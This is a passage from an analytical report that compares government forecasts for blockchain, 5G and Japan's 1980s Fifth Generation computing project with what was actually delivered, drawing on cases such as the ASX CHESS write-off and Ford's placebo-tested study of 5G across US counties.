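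Convergence.Tech, with modelling help from KPMG, estimated that a full rollout could raise an extra A$45 million a year in tax. The estimate comes from the company that would have built the system, but it isn't implausible, because it is only about 8% of the A$582 million a year that the tax office thought it was losing in alcohol duty.

The case is weaker on whether the gain depends on blockchain. The contractor's diagnosis was that the tax office lacked timely, reliable data, and an ordinary database run by the tax office could collect the same records. A blockchain makes it hard to alter an entry afterwards, but a distiller who wants to avoid duty can leave the bottle out. The department had made a similar point in the roadmap, noting that data on a blockchain stays there "even when incorrect or fraudulent". To measure blockchain's net benefit, the pilot would have needed a comparison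 with a plain database. Tax officials were keen on tracing goods, but their interest doesn't show that tracing needs a blockchain.

Akmeemana, the contractor's chief executive, also made an odd case that Australia was in the lead. *How Australia's National Blockchain Roadmap sets an example for the world* calls Australia one of the earliest governments to take this approach, but also says that the country came to the technology fairly late and could therefore learn from other people's trial and error, which is an argument for waiting.

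### The stock exchange

The roadmap's main example of what blockchain could do for Australia was a project at ASX, which runs the country's main stock exchange. After each share trade, ASX has to record the new owner and move the money, which takes a couple of days. It does this with a 25-year-old system called CHESS. In December 2017 it announced that it would replace CHESS with blockchain-based software from an American firm, Digital Asset. Its chief executive said the change would put Australia "at the forefront of innovation in financial markets". ASX is a private company and chose the technology before the government had a strategy, so the roadmap did not cause what followed.

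The department gave the start date as the first half of 2021. A month after the roadmap came out, ASX postponed the launch, citing the pandemic, requests from users and its own readiness. In October 2020 it set a new date of April 2023, partly because record trading that March had convinced it that the new system needed more capacity. On 10 February 2022 it told investors that the project was on track. The next day the securities regulator, ASIC, assured a parliamentary committee that "the technology has actually been built". Six weeks later ASX warned of another delay.

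ASX then hired the consultancy Accenture to review the software. Accenture found it 63% complete, with no certain date for finishing the rest, and ASX stopped the project on 17 November 2022. The committee's account, in Parliament of Australia's *The ASX CHESS Replacement Project*, lists the problems the consultants identified. Some could happen in any large software project, such as missing or inconsistent design documents, and teams at ASX and Digital Asset that worked separately and disagreed about how far along they were.

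One finding was specific to blockchain. Accenture wanted ASX to think harder about the purpose of the "consensus layer", the part where computers agree on what is valid. Consensus is useful when nobody is in charge, but ASX was the central operator of the market. The department had printed a relevant test from the US Department of Homeland Security next to its case study of ASX. Homeland Security advised that blockchain suits uses that need at least three of four things: duplicate copies of the data, transparency, records that nobody can alter, and a consensus mechanism. For anything less, there are probably simpler or cheaper options.

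When it stopped the project, ASX expected to write off A$245–255 million. The final charge was A$251.9 million before tax, or A$176.3 million after it, according to the half-year accounts that ASX (2023) published. Other firms had also spent money getting ready:

- The stockbrokers' association surveyed its members, and the third who replied had spent A$69 million between them.
- Computershare, which keeps share registers, had over 60 people on the project for more than five years and put its costs at A$15–20 million.
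- NSXA, which runs a smaller rival exchange, thought the industry as a whole had sunk more than A$100 million.

The write-off and the stockbrokers' A$69 million alone total about A$321 million, more than fifty times what the government spent on its two pilots. The regulator also noted that firms had put off other work while they prepared for start dates that kept moving.

In 2026 a court ordered ASX to pay A$20.5 million for telling the market in February 2022 that the project was "progressing well", a statement ASX had admitted was misleading (ASIC, *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct*, 2026). The system now being built in its place uses conventional technology. Its first part started work on 20 April 2026, and the second, which covers settlement and the share register, is expected to cost A$270–320 million and arrive in 2029, according to Business News Australia's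 *ASX agrees to pay $20.5m penalty over misleading statements*. That will be about eight years after the start date in the roadmap.

The Straits Times' *Australia's ASX says 'turning point' reached after trading outages* (2026) reports that ASX has suffered trading outages and settlement delays, and that the regulator has ordered it to hold an extra A$150 million in capital and renew its infrastructure. The forecast rollout and use did not happen, and the payoff so far is negative. This case is limited evidence against blockchain, though, because other exchanges do use the technology. Euromoney's *What went wrong with the ASX blockchain landmark?* names Germany's Deutsche Börse and Switzerland's SIX Digital Exchange, but notes that ASX was attempting something larger and more complex than either.

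### Dubai, Malta, Germany and the EU

Dubai's promise was bolder than Australia's and easier to check. In October 2016 its government said it would carry out all the transactions it could on blockchain by 2020, and that this would save 5.5 billion dirhams (about US$1.5 billion) a year in document processing alone. By 2020 it had a shared blockchain platform with a set of projects running on it, but these covered far fewer than all government transactions.

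The closest official result comes from a different programme. In December 2021 the government announced that it had stopped using paper altogether, which it said had saved 1.3 billion dirhams and 14 million working hours. By its own account, replacing paper with digital services of every kind saved less than a quarter of what blockchain was supposed to save each year. The rollout forecast was partly met at best, and the payoff forecast appears to have been badly missed.

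Malta's blockchain strategy aimed more to attract companies than to save money. In 2018 its parliament passed three laws to regulate blockchain businesses, and ministers promoted the country as the "Blockchain Island". Binance, which soon became the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, said that year that it would open an office there. In February 2020 Malta's financial regulator said publicly that Binance was not authorised to operate from the country.

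Malta's strategy may have paid off later in a narrower way. Under the EU's common rules for crypto companies, a licence from one member state is valid in all of them. In January 2025 Malta, whose regulator already had years of practice, was among the first to license large exchanges. European supervisors reviewed one of its early approvals that July and concluded that it should have been more thorough, so some of the advantage may have come from speed rather than expertise.

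Germany's blockchain strategy of September 2019 was closer to a work plan than a forecast. It listed 44 measures for ministries to start by the end of 2021. Germany carried out the most concrete one, passing a law in June 2021 that let companies issue bonds without a paper certificate, including on a blockchain. Siemens used the law to issue a €60 million bond in February 2023, which shows that the law works. Siemens could also have borrowed the money in the usual way, so the net benefit is whatever it saved on banks and paperwork.

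The European Blockchain Services Infrastructure partly met expectations for rollout but largely missed those for use. Twenty-one EU countries and Norway agreed in April 2018 to build a shared blockchain for public services that cross borders, such as checking a diploma from another country. The network exists, but its services were still mostly pilots six years later, when a smaller group of countries set up a new organisation to take it over.

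### Where blockchain did grow

Some of the optimism about blockchain was right, mainly about its use for money. Stablecoins are digital tokens that keep a fixed price against a currency, nearly always the US dollar, and people use them to trade cryptocurrencies and send money abroad. According to Invest in Blockchain, Gartner forecast that various forms of digital cash would account for nearly a quarter of blockchain's value. If that share held in 2025, digital cash would account for about US$44 billion.

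About US$300 billion of stablecoins were in circulation by late 2025, but this is mostly customers' own money on deposit, so it isn't comparable with business value. Issuers put most of it into US government debt and keep the interest, which at 4% would be US$12 billion a year. Users also gain when a transfer is cheaper or faster than a bank's, and people in countries with high inflation gain a way to hold dollars. Those benefits could match or exceed the interest, but they are much harder to measure.

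Tokenised assets, which are bonds, funds or property owned and transferred through entries on a blockchain, are growing too. *ASX eyes bond repo clearing and tokenised collateral* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that ASX itself is now considering tokenised collateral. Some blockchain registries are also operating. Georgia began recording proof of its land titles on a blockchain in 2017, though its land registry was already one of the fastest in the world, so there was little time to save. Dubai's land department started a scheme in 2025 that lets people buy tokenised shares of a property.

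Early national strategies don't seem to have decided which countries gained from blockchain. The United States has probably benefited most from stablecoins, because each dollar token adds to demand for its currency and debt, yet it had no national blockchain strategy when Australia, Dubai and Germany were writing theirs. Dubai is the best counterexample, because it had a plan in 2016 and has attracted many crypto companies. But that plan was about government paperwork, most of the companies came after Dubai set up a specialised regulator in 2022, and low taxes were surely part of the appeal.

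## Did 5G bring the growth that governments forecast?

Governments had far more control over 5G than over blockchain. They license the radio frequencies that mobile networks need, so they can decide who builds a network, when, and how much of the country it must reach. 5G is a useful test of payoff forecasts because operators did build the networks, and in most rich countries nearly everybody now lives within range of a 5G signal. However, operators mostly built the cheaper of two versions of 5G.

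### Basic and standalone 5G

Operators began selling 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, to smartphone users in 2019. Its designers wanted faster mobile internet, connections that respond almost instantly and rarely fail, and support for very large numbers of cheap sensors. Phone users mostly notice the speed, but the larger economic claims, about self-driving cars, remote surgery and automated factories, depended more on quick responses and connected sensors.

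A mobile network has radio equipment on masts and a "core", the central computers that identify each phone and route its data. An operator can offer 5G quickly by putting 5G radios on its masts and keeping its 4G core, which is called basic, or non-standalone, 5G. Standalone 5G has a new core as well. *Entering the 5G Era* (Hong, Ryu and Lee, 2021), a World Bank note on South Korea, explains that operators need the standalone version for very short delays and for "network slicing", or dividing one physical network into several virtual ones, for example to reserve capacity for ambulances. Some industrial uses can run on basic 5G, though, and Korean operators were already selling smart-factory services over it in 2021.

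The Boston Consulting Group's *Accelerating the 5G Economy in the US* explains that the choice of frequency also matters. Low-band signals travel for miles and pass through walls, but carry the least data. Mid-band signals reach about half a mile and carry much more. High-band signals are the fastest, but they fade after about a city block and buildings easily stop them. An operator that covers a country with low-band signals can therefore report almost complete 5G coverage while giving many customers service little better than 4G.

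### How Europe arrived at €113.1 billion

The European Commission's 5G Action Plan, *5G for Europe* (2016), called for early networks by the end of 2018, full commercial services by the end of 2020, and coverage of towns and major transport routes by 2025. Part of the Commission's case was that Europe had lagged in 4G, which was available to more than 75% of Americans in 2015 but only 28% of people in the EU. It headed its list of actions "Keeping Europe ahead in the 5G race".

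The economic figure came from the study that the Commission had ordered from InterDigital Europe and its partners. In its press release, InterDigital (2016) divided the annual benefit between four industries and four settings:

| Where the benefit arises | € billion a year by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Four industries (automotive, healthcare, transport, utilities) | 62.5 |
| Workplaces | 30.6 |
| Non-urban areas | 10.6 |
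| Smart cities | 8.1 |
| Smart homes | 1.3 |
| Total | 113.1 |

InterDigital also gave a figure for each industry: €13.8 billion for automotive, €5.1 billion for transport, €1.1 billion for healthcare and €775 million for utilities. These add up to €20.8 billion, a third of the €62.5 billion. The company called them "strategic benefits", so the other €41.7 billion presumably consists of different kinds of gain in the same industries, but the press release doesn't explain it. On the day of the announcement, TelecomTV's *€56bn to deploy 5G in Europe in 2020* noted that the study could not be found.

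By then the Commission had been using the number incorrectly for two weeks. The Action Plan attributes €114 billion a year to "four key industrial sectors", almost double the study's estimate for those industries, because the Commission also counted the benefits to workplaces, cities, homes and the countryside. Those include social and environmental benefits, many of which would never appear in GDP. InterDigital estimated that 37% of the total, or about €42 billion a year, would go to consumers and society.

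The forecast for jobs has a different basis. InterDigital's press release gives both 2.3 million and 2.4 million jobs, and links them to "trickle-down effects" of €141.8 billion a year from the investment in 5G. An industry website's summary, *5G will generate €16.5b in socio-economic benefits in the UK in 2025*, puts the investment at €56.6 billion by 2020 and calls the mechanism a multiplier. When an operator pays a builder to put up a mast, the builder buys steel, the steelworkers spend their wages, and so on, until each euro has generated about two and a half euros of activity elsewhere. But the builder would probably have had other work, and the operator might have spent the money on fibre instead. Unless the jobs that this work and spending would have supported were subtracted, the figure counts gross jobs. The jobs also come mostly from building 5G, not from using it. The European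 Commission (2016) told the press that its plan had the potential to create two million jobs.

If spending €56 billion once had produced benefits of €113.1 billion a year, the networks would have repaid their cost to society in about six months. Operators didn't rush to build them because most of the benefit would have gone to others. The Commission wrote in the Action Plan that operators wouldn't invest without clear prospects of demand, while industrial customers might wait until someone had built and tested the networks. The €113.1 billion forecast depended on both sides having solved this problem by 2025.

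### What Europe had by 2026

Basic 5G arrived roughly on schedule. The European Commission's *Digital Decade 2026* (2026) puts household coverage at 96.8%, and at 87.9% in rural areas. By these figures, the rollout target was met for basic 5G in towns, but they cover only homes, and the target also included roads and railways. Mid-band 5G, which gives most of the extra speed, reaches 74.8% of households.

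The coverage of standalone 5G depends heavily on who is counting, and how:

- Operators' association Connect Europe's *State of Digital Communications 2026* (2026) reports that standalone networks cover 63% of Europeans.
- The Commission reports that 20.9% of the EU's mobile base stations are standalone.
- The speed-testing company Ookla estimates that standalone 5G is available to only about 2% of European consumers, against 24% in the United States and 80% in China, according to Agence Europe's *Report states network densification in EU remains below level needed*.

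These figures can all be right, because a person can live inside the area a standalone network covers and still have an old phone or a contract that doesn't include it. Availability to actual users is the most relevant of the three measures for the forecast benefits, and IEEE ComSoc's *5G in Europe* gives a similarly low 2.8% for it. Factories are an exception, because some run private 5G networks that would hardly register in consumers' speed tests, but the Commission says the EU trails other regions in private networks too. Worldwide, standalone accounted for 17.6% of 5G speed tests in late 2025, up from 16.2% a year earlier, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026).

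People use even basic 5G less than its coverage suggests. The analysts Opensignal studied 29 European markets in early 2026, and Computer Weekly's *4G persists as 5G availability and usage gap widens across Europe* reports the results. Users' phones showed a 5G signal more than 70% of the time, but connected to it only 14.5% of the time. In Sweden the figures were 93% and 21%. Finland, at 37.9%, was the only country where users spent more than a third of their time on 5G. Download speeds on 5G averaged 191.7 megabits per second, more than three times the 4G average. Ten of the eleven operators with wide standalone coverage also had delays 5% to 32% shorter on it than on basic 5G. Customers might well notice an improvement of that size in an online game, but that is a much more modest benefit than remote surgery.

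Some forecasts of 5G use were too low. The first section quoted a forecast that 5G would account for 20.2% of the world's mobile connections by 2025. Computer Weekly reports that the equipment maker Ericsson counted 3.1 billion 5G subscriptions in early 2026, roughly a third of all mobile subscriptions. People buy a 5G phone when they replace their old one, and operators move them to a 5G plan. A technology can spread quickly when it comes with something people were going to buy anyway, so this growth is weak evidence that they needed 5G.

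Nobody seems to have measured whether the forecast gain of €113.1 billion occurred, and it would be difficult to detect. The study covered 28 countries including Britain, whose share was €16.5 billion, so today's 27 EU members account for €96.6 billion. That is about 0.5% of the EU's GDP, a smaller share than the 2% claimed for Estonia, and it would have built up during a pandemic and an energy crisis.

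Operators' revenues are indirect evidence, but they make it unlikely that hospitals, carmakers and power companies have become a large new market for advanced 5G services, which was the centre of the original forecast. European operators earned an average of €14.9 a month per mobile customer in 2024, after Connect Europe's adjustment for GDP, compared with €15.3 in 2015. Total investment in European telecoms fell by 2% to €64.6 billion, mainly because operators spent less on fibre. Customers did benefit, since mobile traffic rose from 149 to 169 exabytes in 2025 and they now get much more data for about the same money.

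The industry now expects the payoff later. GSMA Intelligence's *The Mobile Economy Europe 2026* (2026), from the research arm of the operators' trade body, predicts that 5G will add more than $160 billion of economic value in Europe by 2030. The estimated cost has also risen. According to the GSMA's *€475 billion required for Europe to complete its 5G journey* (2026), operators need to invest €475 billion in networks by 2035 and will probably have access to only €270 billion. The GSMA represents companies that want cheaper spectrum and more mergers, so it has an interest in reporting a large funding gap, and its €475 billion covers more than the €56 billion in the 2016 study. Even so, €56 billion by 2020 was evidently not enough to build the 5G that the study described.

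### America's forecasts

American politicians described 5G as a race more openly than European politicians did. In April 2019 President Trump called it "a race America must win" and said that the wireless industry would invest $275 billion, create 3 million jobs "very quickly", and add $500 billion to the economy. According to the White House transcript, he attributed these figures to "some estimates". A White House fact sheet credited "a recent study", and the following month the White House's *Ensuring America Reaches Its 5G Potential* (2019) credited "a leading industry association". None of the three gives a date by which the jobs or the $500 billion should appear, so the forecast can't be checked.

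Two later forecasts do have dates. Accenture's *The impact of 5G on the United States economy* covers 2021 to 2025 and predicts up to $1.5 trillion of additional GDP. It also predicts that 5G will "create or transform" up to 16 million jobs, equal to about a tenth of all American workers. A report by the EU's auditors includes Accenture's figure for Europe, up to €1 trillion. The American forecast period is over, but the job forecast is almost impossible to test because any job that involves a 5G phone could arguably count as transformed. Accenture's figure of up to $2.7 trillion for the United States is for sales, not GDP.

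Duarte Melo, Varas and colleagues at BCG made a more careful forecast in 2021 with CTIA, the US wireless industry association. They predicted 5G would contribute $1.4–1.7 trillion to US GDP and create 3.8–4.6 million jobs between 2020 and 2030. About 30% of this would come directly from building networks, and 70% from new uses in other industries. Accenture had forecast roughly the same GDP gain in half the time.

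BCG deserves credit for stating a counterfactual. It compared a smooth rollout of 5G with a scenario where the United States stopped building 5G and 4G kept growing, but more slowly. This is a reasonable way to estimate what the technology is worth, but it is less useful for deciding policy, because no government was considering stopping 5G. The choice was between building it somewhat faster and somewhat slower. BCG estimates that every six-month delay would cost an average of $25 billion over the decade, which is less than 2% of the forecast gain. If such losses simply add up, a country two years late would lose about $100 billion and keep more than 90% of the benefit. BCG warns that a long delay could also erode America's comparative advantage in many industries, but doesn't estimate by how much. It also estimates that a 1% shortfall in skilled workers would cost $20 billion, nearly as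 much as a six-month delay.

The job forecast is harder to believe than the GDP forecast. In 2023 the United States had about 6 million unemployed people, so an extra 4 million jobs would mostly have gone to people who would otherwise have been working elsewhere. BCG doesn't explain in its summary how it allowed for this.

Two years later BCG repeated the same numbers for 2030 but attributed them to "the 5G economy", which it defined as the US economy "as powered by wireless high-speed connectivity". That sounds like a broader category than 5G. BCG also reported that industrial sensors and connected vehicles, which were among the uses that were supposed to bring most of the gain, were still in development and early testing.

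Home internet did grow faster than almost anyone had predicted in the major speeches about 5G. American operators began selling it over their 5G networks, which they can do without digging up streets. They had 3 million customers by the third quarter of 2022, and BCG expected T-Mobile and Verizon to have 11 to 13 million by 2025. The two companies had about 13 million by autumn 2025. Rural households made up about 25% of customers but 18% of the population. Many customers already had cable, so the net benefit is smaller than it would appear from the customer count. Those households got a cheaper or better deal, and cable companies faced more competition.

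### Ford's comparison of 3,000 counties

The most direct test of the American forecasts is *The 5G Promise Falls Short of Reality* (Ford, 2025), which found no sign that counties with more 5G did better economically than counties with less. George Ford is chief economist at the Phoenix Center, a think tank that works on telecoms policy.

His method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Manhattan has more 5G than rural Nebraska and is also much richer, but that shows nothing, because it was richer before 5G. So Ford looked at how far each county's economy changed between 2014–2018, before the rollout, and 2022–2023, after it, and asked whether the change was larger where coverage was greater. In its simplest form his model is

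y(i, t) = δ × T(i) × P(t) + county effect + year effect + error,

where y is the logarithm of an outcome in county i and year t, T is the share of the county with 5G (from 0 to 1), and P is 1 in the years after the rollout and 0 before. The county effect absorbs everything permanent about a county, and the year effect absorbs everything that happened to the whole country that year. The coefficient δ is then the gain from going from no 5G to full coverage. A δ of 0.05 would mean about 5%.

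Ford started with 3,058 counties and kept the 2,935 that had reasonable counterparts for comparison. He measured coverage with the federal broadband map for December 2022, counting only places where 5G offered at least 35 megabits per second. On average, 5G at that speed reached 27% of a county. He looked at employment, wages, the number of business establishments, personal income and GDP.

In Ford's simplest calculation, full 5G coverage was associated with 7% more employment, 7.6% more GDP, and statistically significant gains in the other three outcomes. He then ran a placebo test, using only data from 2014 to 2018 and pretending that 5G had arrived in 2018, when almost no one had it. The test showed an "effect" of 8.7% on employment and 7.9% on GDP, and in four of the five outcomes the placebo effect was larger than the estimate for actual 5G. Operators had built 5G first in places that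 were already growing quickly, so the simple calculation counted that growth as an effect of 5G.

He corrected for this in two ways. He gave more weight to counties that resembled each other in population, population growth and state, and where the placebo test showed a problem he let each county follow its own growth trend. After that, none of the five effects differed significantly from zero:

| Outcome | Simple estimate | Placebo (fake 5G in 2018) | Corrected estimate |
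|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.070 | 0.087 | 0.003 |
| Wages | 0.061 | 0.080 | −0.002 |
| Establishments | 0.054 | 0.087 | 0.005 |
| Personal income | 0.029 | 0.010 | −0.009 |
| GDP | 0.076 | 0.079 | 0.006 |

Ford then dropped the assumption that each extra bit of coverage has the same effect. He sorted counties into ten groups by coverage and compared each of the upper nine with the lowest, which had practically no 5G. None of the 45 comparisons across the five outcomes was statistically significant.

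This is strong evidence against the simple estimates, and any correlation quoted between 5G coverage and growth should have to pass the same placebo test. It is much weaker evidence against the forecasts. Ford reports a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 0.18 for GDP, which implies a standard error of about 0.033 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6% to +7%. BCG's $1.4–1.7 trillion, spread over the decade, is around half of 1% of GDP a year. Even if all of that had gone to the covered places and had arrived by 2023, δ would have been only about 0.01 or 0.02, which is too small to distinguish from zero in Ford's data. His central estimate for GDP, 0.6%, is about the size of the gain BCG forecast.

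The employment estimate is more precise, between about −2% and +2.6%. BCG's full job gain would be 2.4–2.9% of American employment, which is near or above the top of that range, but BCG forecast it for 2030, not 2022. Ford can rule out a transformation as large as the industry described. One claim he quotes likened 5G to the shift from typewriter to computer, and a change like that should have been visible by now in the counties with the best coverage, if it happened within a few years.

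Ford acknowledges several other limits. Covid falls between his "before" and "after" years, and he does not adjust for differences in how well counties recovered. He says that causality is "plausible but not guaranteed". The coverage data are also early, and most of the forecast gain was supposed to come from industrial uses that were still in testing in 2023. Finally, the year effect hides any gain that all counties shared. If 5G made a national delivery company more efficient, customers in every county would benefit, including those without 5G, and the method would count that gain as part of the year effect.

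A smaller problem is that Ford's text and table are inconsistent about which outcomes passed the checks that decide whether a county needs its own trend. In the text, GDP passes. In the table, GDP fails and personal income passes. If the table is right, he may have estimated the GDP effect with the wrong version of the model. The corrected estimates are all close to zero, so this probably doesn't change the conclusion, but it is a reason to want a second study.

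BCG did cite evidence that an effect should exist. Research from the American Enterprise Institute linked the pace of mobile adoption to economic activity in the 4G period. That research is relevant, but it covers an earlier generation of networks, and operators built 4G first in growing places, as they did with 5G. A study that found a positive effect of 5G would be more convincing if it included a placebo test with a fake rollout date.

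### South Korea, which came first

South Korea is the best test of the claim that being early pays. In 2017 its government made the world's first commercial 5G service a national goal, and on 3 April 2019 the country's three operators, SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus, achieved it, a few hours ahead of Verizon in the United States. Less than a week later the government published its 5G+ Strategy. It chose ten industries, including network equipment, smartphones, robots and drones, and five services, such as smart factories and digital healthcare. Hong and colleagues list its main goals:

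| Goal | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the 5G+ industries | – | 180 trillion won |
| Exports | US$10 billion | US$73 billion |
| Jobs | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Share of the world market | 10% | 15% |

(Some reports give the export goal as 73 billion won, which would be only about US$60 million.) These are targets, but they are clearly also steep predictions about payoff and lead. Exports would have to grow by 64% a year to get from $10 billion to $73 billion in four years. The 180 trillion won equals about 9% of South Korea's GDP in 2019, although it measures production rather than value added.

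The final year of the plan isn't over, and there is no official tally to compare with these goals. Any future tally will be difficult to interpret. Smartphones are among the ten industries, and Samsung was already one of the world's largest phone makers. When Samsung sells a 5G phone to someone who would otherwise have bought one of its 4G phones, the 5G+ industries grow without adding to the Korean economy. The exports that 5G added could therefore be far lower than the total for these industries.

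South Korea's exports grew by 93.7% in the year to October 2026, and the Ministry of Finance and Economy's *Current Economic Situation, November 2026* (2026) attributes the growth to semiconductors, computers and cosmetics. Phones and base stations contain semiconductors, but the country's 5G strategy neither predicted nor caused this boom, so the government shouldn't count those chip exports as a result of the strategy.

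The rollout went well, at least for basic 5G. By March 2021 the operators had built 149,038 mid-band base stations, more than they were required to have by 2023. Service indoors and in sparsely populated areas was still poor enough at the time that some customers started a class-action lawsuit. 5G now covers 99.9% of the population. Use has grown, though more slowly than planned. 5G took 19 months to reach 10 million subscribers, compared with 14 months for 4G. The government's target was for 5G to reach 70% by 2025, but Connect Europe puts it at 60.2% of mobile connections for that year.

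South Korea's high-band 5G network failed. The country was the first to allocate mid-band and 28 GHz high-band frequencies at the same time, and the 28 GHz band was supposed to provide the fastest speeds. By March 2021 the operators had reported just 91 base stations for it. The government withdrew the 28 GHz licences of KT and LG Uplus in late 2022 and SK Telecom's in 2023 (discussed in Larsson and Björnson's podcast on the lessons of 5G). A new company, Stage X, won the frequencies at auction in 2024, but the government cancelled the award because it judged that the company hadn't raised the capital it had promised. The operators had good commercial reasons for building so little. A 28 GHz signal fades after a city block, so the network needed a very large number of masts, and hardly any customers had a use for it.

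South Korea fined its three mobile operators about $25 million for exaggerating 5G speeds, according to IEEE ComSoc's *South Korea's top 3 telcos reinvent themselves as "AI Companies"*. They had advertised up to 20 gigabits per second, but the average in official tests in 2021 was about 0.8.

In a review of 5G that introduces its plans for 6G, SK Telecom (2023) says that 5G had no "killer service", meaning one popular enough to make people want the network. Self-driving cars, virtual reality, remote surgery and 3D video had all been candidates, but none had become mainstream. The company blames clumsy devices, immature technology, regulation and "low or absent market demand" more than the network itself. This is a convenient conclusion for a network operator, but it fits the American evidence that industrial uses were slow to develop. SK Telecom also admits that a "more objective view" of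 5G's prospects would have helped to manage expectations.

It also gives a technical reason why 5G felt disappointing. The move from 3G to 4G brought a new radio method and much wider channels. 5G refined the method that 4G already used, so customers couldn't immediately get another jump of the same size. Signals at 5G's frequencies also don't travel as far, so the company needed many more masts to match its 4G coverage, which customers expected it to do soon. Because the company launched first, customers were paying for the new service while it was still being built.

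Some early signs of 5G's success reflected who bought it first, the same problem as in Ford's counties. In February 2020 SK Telecom's 5G subscribers were using virtual reality seven times as much as its 4G subscribers. Three years later the company listed virtual reality among the services that hadn't caught on, so the 4G subscribers had probably used it very little. In February 2021 the average Korean 5G user consumed 23.4 gigabytes a month, almost three times as much as a 4G user. By 2023 SK Telecom reported that its own 5G customers used only a little over 50% more data than its 4G customers. The two figures cover different groups of people, but a likely reason for the fall is that the heaviest users switched first and ordinary ones followed.

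Koreans did benefit from 5G. In the 2021 tests, 5G downloads were more than five times as fast as 4G. SK Telecom says that a gigabyte now costs over 70% less on 5G than on 4G, and that the new frequencies arrived in time to stop its 4G network from filling up as people watched more video. Without 5G, customers in Seoul would probably have had slower service or higher prices. But the benefit was carrying more of the same traffic at a lower cost, which would be worth about as much to a country that built its network in 2021 as to one that built it in 2019.

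Being first doesn't seem to have left South Korea ahead, except in coverage:

| Measure | South Korea | United States | China | Japan | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population with 5G coverage, 2025 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 96% | 97% | 94.9% |
| 5G share of mobile connections, 2025 | 60.2% | 73.4% | 70.4% | 51.3% | 43% |
| Standalone share of base stations, 2025 | 26.2% | 36.2% | 34.8% | 26.3% | 20.9% |
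| Revenue per mobile user, 2024, adjusted for GDP | €21.7 | €26.1 | €18.3 | €21.3 | €14.9 |

The standalone figures come from the European Commission and cover the EU; the others come from Connect Europe. China started selling 5G seven months after South Korea, and Japan started almost a year after South Korea. China has since passed South Korea in both 5G use and standalone networks. South Korea's early launch may be part of the reason. The quickest way to be first was to use the 4G core, and in April 2021, two years after the launch, none of the three Korean operators had a commercial standalone network. But the early launch can't be the only reason, because the United States launched in the same week and did better on both measures.

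South Korea's government claimed that an early lead would bring exports, jobs and market share, but the available evidence gives little reason to think that a few months' head start produced them. This doesn't show that the country lost by going early, and its equipment makers may have gained experience that doesn't appear in these numbers. SK Telecom expects 6G to arrive around 2030, and the five services it lists as promising for 6G are the same ones it says people expected from 5G: self-driving vehicles, flying taxis, virtual and augmented reality, holograms and digital twins (live computer models of physical objects).

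## What did the AI programmes of the 1980s promise and deliver?

In 1982 Japan's government gave itself ten years to build computers that could reason. Nobody knew how to do this, which made it a harder task than 5G, where engineers already knew how to build the networks when governments forecast the gains. Other governments saw Japan's plan as a threat, and within two years Britain, the United States and the European Community had started large computing programmes of their own. Their officials warned, much as officials do now, that a country would lose out by standing aside, and enough time has passed to check those warnings.

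### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The project came from Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), and foreigners took it seriously because of MITI's earlier work on memory chips. From 1976 the ministry and a group of Japanese firms spent $350 million on chip research over four years. According to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Foreign Information Technology Research and Development*, this research led to the first 64K memory chip on the world market.

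MITI announced the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in October 1981. The first four generations of computers had been distinguished by their hardware, which went from vacuum tubes to transistors, integrated circuits and then chips with many thousands of components, but the fifth would be distinguished by what it could do. People would talk to it in ordinary language, and it would understand speech and pictures, learn, and make decisions. MITI expected the machines to help Japan save energy, cope with an ageing population, and raise productivity in industries such as farming and services. These were claims about payoffs, though vaguer than the ones made for 5G.

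The researchers chose a method called logic programming, which French and British computer scientists had developed in the 1970s. The programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out the steps, which the programmer would have to list in an ordinary program. Suppose the facts are that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carl's parent, and the rule is that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If someone asks who Carl's grandparent is, the computer finds Carl's parent, Bob, and then Bob's parent, Ann. Each of these steps is an inference. A hard question can have an enormous number of possible chains of inferences, so the planners wanted machines with many processors that would follow different chains at the same time. They aimed for 100 million to a billion inferences a second, when existing logic machines managed about 10,000.

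Eight electronics companies lent engineers to a new laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, insisted on researchers under 35. When his hardware team brought him a two-year schedule they already thought reckless, he told them to finish in a year and a half. Some of the companies doubted the idea and expected it to embarrass Japan.

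Western governments also overestimated the budget. Early reports put MITI's seed money at about $450 million, with industry expected to match or even double it. At the 1981 rate of about 220 yen to the dollar, $450 million was roughly ¥99 billion. Japan spent a little over half of that, ¥54.15 billion, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The paper's dollar figure, $416.54 million, is close to the early reports because Ishikawa converts at about 130 yen to the dollar.

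ICOT finished in March 1993, a year late. It had built parallel machines with hundreds of processors, along with their programming languages and operating system, and the fastest reached roughly the low end of the target speed range. The machines could not hold a conversation or learn in the way MITI had described. ICOT therefore partly met the rollout claim, but only for the hardware.

Foreign scientists who assessed the project in 1992 praised the research. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, thought ICOT had shown that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and that parallelism brought "enormous gains". He knew the ICOT researchers and was judging their technical work, so his praise is weak evidence of economic benefits. The project's predictions about use and payoff did not come true. As Haridi and Sundström point out in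 *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, ICOT's planners had predicted growing demand for applications that needed logical reasoning, but the demand went to other machines. Most of ICOT's software also ran only on its own special hardware, which, they explain, prevented other researchers from using it and sending back improvements. MITI released the software publicly only at the end of the project.

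The project had motives besides economic gain. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, quotes his own comment, written after he visited ICOT ten years earlier, that the project should raise Japan's prestige and answer the accusation that the country only exploited knowledge from abroad. The project did better on these aims than on economic gain, because ICOT did original work that foreign scientists came to see.

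### The warnings

The best-known warning came from Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck, who published a book on the project in 1983. In a magazine extract, *The fifth generation*, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) wrote that Japan's plan would give the country an "unequivocal advantage over the rest of the world", perhaps by the mid-1990s, and that even partial success would put it far ahead in the world's information business. They described the United States as trailing along in "diffuse indecision" and argued that it had no real choice about joining in: "We can decide when we shall participate, not if."

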